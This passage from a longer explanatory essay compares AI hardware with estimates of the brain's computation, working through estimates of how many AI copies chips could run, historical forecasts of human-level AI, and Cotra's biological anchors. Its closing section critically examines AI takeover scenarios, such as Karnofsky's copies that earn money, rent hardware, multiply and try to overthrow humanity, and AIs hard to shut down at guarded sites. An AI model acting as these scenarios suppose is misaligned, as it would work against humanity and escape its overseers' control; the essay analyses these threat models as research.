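| One model per ten chips, 10 copies each | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times as fast reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440 and the total output by a factor of 15. The estimate for the faster arrangement also assumes that the links between chips cause no delay.

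The cache size in this example may be too small. Dean's model has 250 layers with lists of 50,000 numbers. If it stored two full lists per layer for each token, at half a byte per number, 20,000 tokens would take 250 gigabytes, ten times his figure, and only 44 copies would fit. Many models store much shorter lists, so 25 gigabytes is possible, but the number of copies depends on how much the model compresses its cache.

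Long texts also reduce the number of copies that fit on a chip. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often need to keep a long record of what they have read and done. At 25 gigabytes per 20,000 tokens, a text of 262,000 tokens takes about 330 gigabytes, and the chip has room for only 33 copies.

This is a problem for the estimate of 30 copies per H100. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy could have at most 2.7 gigabytes, even if the parameters took up no space. With a text of 262,000 tokens, that leaves only about 10 kilobytes per token, less than a hundredth of what Dean allows for his much larger model. The H100s might be able to do the arithmetic for 6 million copies, but they would have enough memory for that many only if the texts were short.

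For these reasons, newer estimates specify the length of the text and a minimum speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models requests with 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of input and assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis replays the work of real coding agents and measures how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while keeping each one fast enough.

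### Counting work instead of copies

A copy that produces 10 tokens per second may take more or less time than a person to finish the same job. Epoch tried to account for this when it estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in late 2025 for tasks its models could already do.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced per day:

- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, which could do around 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per day after allowing for low utilisation. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, this gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
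- ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages per day. At 4,000 tokens per message, this comes to 16 trillion tokens. Other programs that use the model add about a quarter as many again, for a total of 20 trillion.

Epoch's median estimate of OpenAI's output was 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output equalled that of about 80 million workers.

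But GPT-5 often uses more tokens than a person would for the same task. In software tests by the research organisation METR, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A person's thinking in that hour would amount to roughly 30,000 tokens. By this measure, 19 trillion tokens a day equal the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

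Epoch AI also calculated that 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per day is enough for about 100,000 brains at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each. It describes this as around 500 times smaller than its estimate of 7 million workers, but the ratio is only about 70. Part of that gap arises because the workers think for eight hours a day and the brains for 24. If the brains also worked eight-hour days, the same FLOP would be enough for about 350,000 of them, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

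The same correction applies to the 6 million copies on 200,000 chips, which together produce 60 million tokens per second. If they needed as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did in METR's tests, they would do the work of 220,000 to 2.2 million people at any moment. Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses the prices of AI models and of H100s to estimate that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. By that estimate, 200,000 H100s would do the work of 400,000 experts, which is within the same range.

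These figures are much closer to the middle brain count than 6 million is. But they apply only to tasks that the models can finish, and they can rise or fall quickly. A model that solves problems with fewer tokens does more work on the same chips. A system that gets its best results by making a hundred attempts and choosing one uses a hundred copies for one job.

### Several hundred million copies from one training run

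Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a model has enough hardware to run a great many copies. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used this fact in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined that the first AI able to do nearly everything a person can do from a computer would appear around 2036. He assumed that training it would take 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and running one copy 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s:

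10<sup>30</sup> FLOP ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

With as much computation as the training took, the developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion.

The result can be read as a number of brains because the figure for the computation needed to run each copy comes from a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI progress from estimates of the brain's computation. That figure is a tenth of her central estimate, which would give 30 million copies. The computation needed for training is about 50,000 times the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that AI 2027 lists for GPT-4.

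One can do the same calculation for a model instead of a brain. Dean expected training runs to reach about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by early 2027, for a model with 10 trillion active parameters. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that much computation could produce 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. This is enough to run about 3 million copies, a hundredth of Karnofsky's number, for a year at 10 tokens per second each.

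In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also starts from the resources used for training. He defines "powerful AI" partly as a model whose training resources could run millions of copies of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He says this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, but he doesn't derive the numbers from an estimate of how much computation the brain or the model performs.

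If human speed is 10 tokens per second and each token takes 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, running a million instances at 10 times human speed would take about 330,000 H100s at 30% utilisation. Running them at 100 times human speed would take 3.3 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years. A million instances are therefore plausible by 2027 even at the higher speed, as long as the model doesn't need much more than 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token and most of the company's chips are available to run it.

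Amodei also imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Under the same assumptions, running it would require about 17 million H100s.

### The copies in AI 2027

Dean's forecast starts from memory bandwidth, because generating text usually depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic. He assumes that the leading AI company will use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, and will give about equal priority to the number of copies and their speed.

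| Quarter of 2027 | H100-equivalents | Parameters | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 |
| Second | 600,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 |
| Third | 800,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 |
| Fourth | 1 million | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 |

The forecast's summary is more generous than this table, with about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. By that conversion, 430 tokens per second is only about 32 times human speed. The scenario itself has fewer copies. According to the study notes in Knowt's *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-3 has 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed in March 2027, and its successor, Agent-4, has 300,000 at 50 times in September.

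Dean's forecast for early 2027 would be hard to meet. At two FLOP per parameter, 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model running at 230 tokens per second need 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, which is 3.5 times the 16-bit peak of 400,000 H100s. If the chips did 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast, the copies would still need 86% of the peak, far more than text generation achieves today. The forecast for the end of the year is easier to meet because Dean expects the best model to shrink to 2 trillion parameters. The copies forecast for that date would need about 26% of the 4-bit peak.

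That smaller model matters more than the extra chips, because the computation needed per token falls by a factor of five from the first quarter to the fourth, while the hardware grows by a factor of only 2.5. A brain count would not reflect this improvement, since it uses the same number of FLOP/s for every mind.

### Many small minds

The largest published numbers come from assuming that a mind can run on a small model. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* makes two forecasts. One starts from how many people and companies might want AI friends, therapists, employees and so on. The other starts from the world's supply of AI chips and assumes that a small share of it runs digital minds, each of which needs as much computation as Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters.

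With 0.01% of the world's computing power and moderate growth in chips, this gives 44 million digital minds in 2030, or 508 million with 0.1% and faster growth. At 10 tokens per second, a model of this size needs 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, so if a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the same amount of computation could run about 7,000 copies of the model. Shiller concludes that demand will probably limit the number of digital minds more than chip supply does.

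His numbers also include minds that don't run at the same time. He expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so a single running copy could provide 28 friends if their conversations never overlapped. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* counts these as 28 individuals because each has its own relationship with a user, even though one model on one group of chips might provide them all. Counting the models stored in memory would give a far smaller number.

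| Estimate | Number of minds | What it divides |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, on Cold Takes | 300 million for a year | Training computation by a brain-based running cost |
| Epoch AI | 7 million workers | Tokens per day by the tokens in a person's workday |
| Dean | 300,000 to 600,000 at 230 to 430 tokens per second | Memory and bandwidth by the needs of a large model |
| Amodei | Millions at 10 to 100 times human speed | Part of a definition, with no calculation |
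| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | 44 to 508 million in 2030 | A small share of the world's chips by the cost of a small model |

### All the chips in the world

In some takeover scenarios, an AI seizes much of the world's computing hardware. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, calculated how many brains that hardware could run. She estimated the combined capacity of all the world's computers at 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Published estimates for the brain ranged from 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, with a median of 10<sup>18</sup>. At the median, the world's hardware equalled between a few hundred and about 1,500 brains. Even at the lowest brain estimate, it equalled only about 50 million. Grace compared the median result to a company that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages.

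AI chips alone now exceed those totals many times over. Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate for dense 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One of Google's TPU7x chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* covers the largest designers and includes chips no longer in use, but Epoch expects these to make little difference because most of the chips counted are new.

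By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running. The total sold by mid-2025 was about 12 million, and Epoch AI has since found that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. This implies about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

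| Method | Minds on 31 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Brain count at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 3.1 billion |
| Brain count at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 31 million |
| Brain count at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 310,000 |
| Brain count at Grace's median of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 31,000 |
| Copy count at 30 copies per H100 | 930 million |

Their combined 16-bit peak, about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, is 20 to 150 times Grace's totals for 2016, although her figures probably refer to more precise arithmetic. Replacing her median estimate for the brain with Carlsmith's multiplies the number of brains by a thousand, which is a larger difference than ten years of new hardware makes. The same peak is about enough to run Karnofsky's 300 million copies at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each.

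No single company controls most of these chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its computing power that year roughly equally between research and running models for customers. At 30 copies per chip, half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents could have run about 26 million copies at once.

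The stock is growing about as fast as Dean predicted. He expected 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports that Epoch expects the total to double about every nine months and reach roughly 200 million by the end of 2028. That would be enough to run 200 million brains if each needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or 6 billion copies at 30 per H100.

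The number of copies may grow faster than this, because newer chips have improved more in memory and chip-to-chip links than in arithmetic. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Epoch assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and processes about a thousand new ones per request. On these assumptions, one GB300, a recent NVIDIA chip, can serve eight times as many requests as an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate. The GB300's advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

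These capacities are calculated, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted rate. Epoch also expects growth to slow, because it calculates that NVIDIA's next generation will improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

### Fourteen thousand years in sixteen hours

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of a fictional AI called Sable, which runs on 200,000 GPUs. Its developer leaves it to work on mathematical problems for 16 hours. Sable thinks mostly in vectors, lists of 16,384 numbers, instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a video version of the story quotes the book's calculation. Each GPU produces 100 vectors per second:

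100 vectors × 200,000 GPUs × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

The book then counts each vector as one English word and assumes that a person thinks 200 words per minute for 16 hours a day, or about 70 million words per year. At that rate, a trillion words take about 14,000 years. The unrounded total of 1.15 trillion would take 16,400 years, or about 8,700 at Epoch's rate of 380 words per minute. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a vector might contain more meaning than a word, in which case the time would be longer.

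The hardware could plausibly produce this many vectors. If each vector took 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, Sable's chips would each run at about a tenth of an H100's peak rate. Over the 16 hours, Sable would produce as much as 6 million people thinking at 200 words per minute.

But the 14,000 years measures throughput. If each GPU follows one line of thought at 100 vectors per second, it produces 5.8 million vectors in 16 hours, about as many as a person thinks in 30 days. Sable therefore does 200,000 months of thinking in parallel, which is equivalent to 14,000 years of one person's thinking only if the work divides well among the GPUs.

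Yudkowsky and Soares assume that their fictional AI, Sable, performs better the more machines it runs on. They compare it to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. Today's language models don't combine into one mind this way. For its video, AI in Context changed Sable into many separate copies that think in tokens, to make it more like current AI systems.

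## Does matching the brain's computation bring matching ability?

The number of brains or copies that a data centre could run indicates its abilities only if a machine with a brain's FLOP/s can do what a brain does. Moravec and Kurzweil based forecasts on a version of this idea. They predicted when a computer with the brain's processing power would reach a certain price, and expected human-level AI at about that time or soon after. Several of the dates they predicted have now passed.

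### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

In the early 1970s, most AI researchers thought that existing computers were fast enough. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, believed that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs instead. Moravec disagreed because his computer, which did a million operations per second, was far too slow even to process stereo images in real time. He later recalled that he first estimated the brain's computation at 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. He thought an Apollo-scale effort could build a machine that fast within about ten years by linking a million microprocessors.

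Nobody funded that project, so his later forecasts were about cheap computers. The table compares them with Kurzweil's.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Predicted date | When hardware got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Early 2010s, counting only the graphics card |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | $1,000 | 2020s | About 2025 at 8 bits, counting only the chip |
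| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 | About 2023 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2008 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 | About 2020 | Not yet |

Supercomputers reached 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second long before cheap machines did. In 2004, Virginia Tech passed that mark with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that nobody would use a computer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so human-level AI would have to wait until hardware matching one brain cost about $1,000.

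Moravec's 1980s forecast requires 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second per dollar. In a chart of Epoch AI data by Steven Ponce, the best-value GPU offered about half that figure in 2008 and more than 50 times that figure in 2022. Graphics cards probably reached it in the early 2010s, about a decade earlier than Moravec forecast. But Grace (2015) estimated that a billion FLOP/s still cost $3, three times Moravec's price. When computing reached his price depends on which hardware one counts, as a graphics card can't run without the rest of a computer.

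Moravec's 1998 forecast requires 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second per dollar, or 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000. Epoch AI measures chips in bit-operations, counting an 8-bit operation as eight. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second. At that price, $1,000 buys 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so chips reached Moravec's figure on time. With 16-bit numbers, $1,000 buys 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>, slightly less than the forecast requires.

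Kurzweil set higher targets. In 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported his prediction that a $1,000 computer would match the brain. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an article for Scientific American, he expected this by around 2020, at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses 10<sup>16</sup> and gives the year as 2023.

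Hardware missed both dates. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that, by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in 2023. At Epoch AI's prices for the end of 2025, $1,000 still bought only 1/57 of 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second in about 2036.

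Kurzweil overestimated how fast the price of computing would fall. He wrote in 2005 that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, which would have multiplied it by about 260,000 by 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he says it had grown 11,200-fold since 2005, and that he is still on schedule. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that Kurzweil's curve, which begins in 1900, continued through 2023, and that recent estimates of a doubling every two to three years are a poor guide to the future.

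By 2024, Kurzweil had also lowered his estimate for the brain from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>. By the lower estimate, $1,000 of hardware matched a brain in 2023. Both estimates lie within Carlsmith's range, so the same forecast can look right or wrong by a factor of a hundred, depending on which one is used.

### Why they expected ability to follow

Moravec argued that AI programs had improved at about the same pace as the computers available to researchers. With 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), a vision program could follow a white line, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on letter shapes that programmers had described by hand, but at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

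Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's specialised chess chips, or a thirtieth of his estimate. Since Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, the estimate would be right if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found this plausible but had no measurement of it.

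His own figures show that such a rating is a poor guide to performance on a particular task. Outside chess, Deep Blue had only about a thousand MIPS. People do general calculations at less than a millionth of one MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. A brain rated at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second therefore does arithmetic at least 10<sup>14</sup> times slower than its rating. A computer with the same rating would be vastly better than a person at arithmetic, whether or not it could hold a conversation.

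Kurzweil called processing power necessary but not sufficient, and considered software more important. He expected people to have largely mastered that software by 2029, mainly by scanning the brain and copying its methods. Today's language models instead learn from enormous amounts of text, so the hardware forecasts should not be credited with predicting how AI would develop. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes two reviews of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Volunteers judged 42% of his predictions for 2009 true, but only 24% of those for 2019. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 came true later, which suggests that he was better at predicting what would happen than when. Because the reviews cover many kinds of technology, they are only indirect evidence about estimates of the brain's computation.

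### Running a mind and training one

A brain's FLOP/s can at most indicate how much hardware a trained AI needs to run. The computation needed to train the AI requires a separate estimate. In 1998, Moravec imagined that manufacturers would train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into every robot.

The nearest human equivalent to training is growing up. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, its total over the first 30 years is:

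10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 30 years × 31.5 million seconds per year ≈ 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The largest training runs now use far more computation. In this table, the GPT-3 figure comes from Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and the GPT-4 figure from AI 2027. The figure for the largest run known in January 2025 comes from Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), and the last row is Epoch AI's highest published estimate as of September 2025.

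| Training run | FLOP | 30-year lifetimes at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | At 10<sup>15</sup> | At 10<sup>17</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Largest known in January 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Largest estimate by September 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

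If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the middle estimate, GPT-4's training took as much computation as 20 people's brains do in their first 30 years. GPT-4 still couldn't do everything that a 30-year-old can, so 30 years' worth of brain computation is not enough to produce human ability with the methods used so far, unless the brain does much more than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. If it does 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, no training run used more than 30 years' worth until 2025.

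People may also need less computation to learn because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, while a language model usually starts training with random parameters. Moravec noted that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to list the connections between 100 billion neurons. He concluded that people must learn most of what they know. But a few billion bits could describe a very efficient way to learn, and counting a person's FLOP from birth leaves out whatever computation went into evolving it.

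Language models also need far more text than people do. Our World in Data puts GPT-4's training data at about 9.75 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words per minute for 16 hours a day would read 2.5 billion words in 30 years, so GPT-4's training data was almost 4,000 times larger. (This comparison leaves out everything people learn by looking, listening and acting.) But a model has to be trained only once, and every copy starts with everything it learned, while each person has to learn separately. Five hundred lifetimes of computation may therefore be a modest amount for training a model that runs as millions of copies.

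### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published the best-known attempt to turn estimates of the brain's computation into a date for human-level AI. Open Philanthropy had asked her for a forecast, as Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, his first review of her work. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when a developer could afford it.

For her main estimates, Cotra assumed that the finished model would need roughly as much computation to run as a brain. She then used results from existing neural networks, which suggest that larger models need more training examples. The last factor was the time horizon, meaning how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did:

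training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples

The time horizon greatly affects how much computation training takes. Suppose a model runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and needs 10<sup>14</sup> examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Hour-long examples raise the total to 3.6 × 10<sup>32</sup>, and year-long examples raise it to about 3 × 10<sup>36</sup>. A model can learn to predict the next word from very short examples, but it might need much longer ones to learn how to run a company.

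Cotra called these estimates biological anchors and added several others. One was based on the computation of a human lifetime. Another was based on the total computation done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, estimated at more than 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, most of it by tiny worms called nematodes. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

To estimate the date, she projected how much computation developers could afford, accounting for growth in spending, falling hardware prices and algorithmic progress (better methods that achieve the same result with fewer FLOP). Her median forecast was that the product of these three factors, called effective compute, would reach the level needed for human-level AI in the 2050s.

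### The objection that brains and AI use computation differently

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this method could not work. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. A machine that works differently from a brain can use far more or far less of any resource, including FLOP. He expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought researchers would find new methods that would make her calculation irrelevant.

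Algorithmic progress supports the first part of this objection. According to Epoch AI figures that Alexander cites, better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, or about 240 over five years. If the computation needed for an ability can fall this quickly, that ability doesn't require a fixed number of FLOP. Cotra's model allowed for such progress, but she had to guess how fast it would be.

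That guess was the model's largest error. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, a newer network needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers can't directly measure and improve something that nobody has built yet. Alexander explains that, according to later research, progress is instead faster on difficult tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

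Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that much of the forecast depended on it, though he mainly criticized her assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, objected that she used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

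Alexander thinks the model was otherwise impressive. Spending and hardware prices changed roughly as Cotra expected, and AI improved mainly because developers used more computation. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and his median date for human-level AI was 2043. John Crox reviewed Davidson's model in 2025 and found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Using the corrected rates moved the model's date to 2030.

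A rough calculation shows why growth matters so much. By Alexander's account, the model had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year, this takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes less than 12. The uncertainty about the brain matters less than one might expect, because at 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows by the whole width of Carlsmith's range in four years. (The delay would be longer if a model with more FLOP/s also needed more training examples, as Cotra assumed.)

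Alexander notes that 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect. The match doesn't confirm the model, because those people have seen the same progress that was used to correct its rates. Nobody can check the date until human-level AI arrives or 2030 passes without it. Alexander also admits that he can't tell whether Cotra's average of many anchors gave a plausible value because the method was good or by luck.

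Alexander is less convinced by the second part of Yudkowsky's objection, since he has seen no new method that breaks the trend. The closest candidate is test-time compute, the extra computation that models have used for long chains of reasoning since around 2024. He thinks this change is too small to explain Cotra's error, but it makes comparisons with the brain harder because the same trained model's performance now depends on how long it runs.

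### What today's models can do with less than a brain's FLOP/s

METR tests AI models mostly on software tasks and compares them with skilled people. It defines a model's time horizon as how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's table from January 2026, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

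GPT-5 can match a skilled person on some demanding work with less arithmetic than a brain does, at least on the middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically writes 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the model's size, this takes between 10<sup>16</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. A brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s does 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour, or 6 to 360 times as much. If the brain does only 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, it does 3.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in an hour, which is within GPT-5's range.

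GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes means that it fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, while people routinely work on one project for weeks or months. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, guessed that an AI would need a horizon between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. METR's tests can't measure much beyond 16 hours, or about two working days, so they don't show how close the newest models are to that range.

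More computation can fix some failures. Our World in Data reports that early language models struggled to add three-digit numbers, that larger ones could do it easily, and that the ability appeared rather suddenly at a certain size. GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs in 2019, but by some accounts it couldn't reliably count to ten. Nobody could have predicted this difference from GPT-2's FLOP count, because the model used the same network and the same amount of arithmetic per token for both tasks.

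### What an estimate for the brain is still good for

The brain is a physical system that can do everything people do on 20 watts. If Carlsmith is right that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is probably enough for a program to match the brain's abilities, then about one H100, which cost $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's prices, is fast enough to run such a program. Even if the program needed 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a hundred H100s would be enough, at about $2.6 million. A lack of computing speed would then not be a good reason to think human-level AI is impossible on today's chips, provided the program also fits in their memory.

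The estimate doesn't support Kurzweil's claim that this much processing power is necessary, and GPT-5 may already do some software tasks with less. So human-level AI could arrive before or after a machine of a given price matches the brain's processing power.

The comparison with the brain also gives little guidance about how much computation training requires. A lifetime at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough only for a learner that starts with what a newborn inherits, and developers have already used 500 times as much. Repeating all of evolution might be enough for a learner that starts from nothing, but it would take more than 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, at least 20 trillion times the largest training run in the table. The real requirement could be anywhere between these figures or below them, and it depends on learning methods that researchers are still changing.

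McCarthy and Moravec could therefore each have been right about part of the problem. The computers of the 1970s were probably too slow, as Moravec thought, since they did a million operations per second and even Carlsmith's lowest estimate for the brain is ten million times that. But once the hardware exists, the remaining wait depends on software, and we can't predict how long the software will take from the brain's FLOP/s.

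## Do these comparisons support the claims made in AI takeover scenarios?

Several well-known scenarios in which AI takes over the world start from the speed of chips or the number of minds they could run. Their argument has five steps:

1. Each copy of a future AI can do what a capable person can do at a computer.
2. Someone can run a very large number of copies at once.
3. The copies think faster than people.
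4. They act together, against human interests.
5. A group like this could overpower humanity.

Comparing chips with brains directly helps us estimate how many copies of an AI could run and how fast. It helps us estimate their ability only if equal computation brings equal ability, which it often doesn't. We can't infer from FLOP/s whether the copies would cooperate with one another or turn against people. In his post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes that the AIs try to overthrow humanity and considers only whether they would succeed. Amodei thinks his country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", and that the key question is how likely it is to try.

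The scenarios rely on different steps of the argument.

| Scenario | Ability of each AI | Number | Speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A skilled remote worker | Several hundred million | Human speed is enough | As much as the training run used |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Far beyond any person | One AI on many chips | Physics permits 10,000 times human speed | 200,000 GPUs in their story |
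| Byrnes | Beyond the best human scientists | A million or more | Faster than people | About one gaming GPU to match a person |

### A population of ordinary minds

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. The several hundred million AI copies in his scenario would outnumber Google's employees by more than a thousand to one, and the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips, and they might soon number in the billions. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack our civilisation through the internet.

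Nobody yet has the hardware for the training run Karnofsky assumes. It would use 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, which would take all of the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 a year at their peak rate. In a 2022 critique of Karnofsky's post, a self-described non-specialist estimated the cost at $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. The critic expected governments to pay for such a project and direct it towards military uses.

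The critic also doubted that anyone could put so many copies to work. A manager with a million new employees would first have to write job descriptions and decide who reports to whom. A million drones watching a city might be easy to manage, but even a thousand office workers have to do their tasks in the right order and avoid undoing each other's work. Inventions must also be manufactured, tested, approved by regulators and sold. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, while the critic expected the first developer to keep its lead for only six months to two years.

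These problems may have solutions. Research might be easy to divide into separate tasks, companies would have years to prepare, and more capable copies could manage the others. The critic still found an AI takeover plausible and thought it didn't require hundreds of millions of copies. Rivalry between the United States and China could make a takeover easier, because governments might build guarded research sites with their own power supply, where AIs would be hard to shut down.

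### Why a million copies don't finish a million times sooner

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes how much faster a job gets when more workers share it:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of workers, and s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence because each step needs the result of the last. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, including 5 weeks of such steps. The table shows how long it would take with more copies, all working at human speed.

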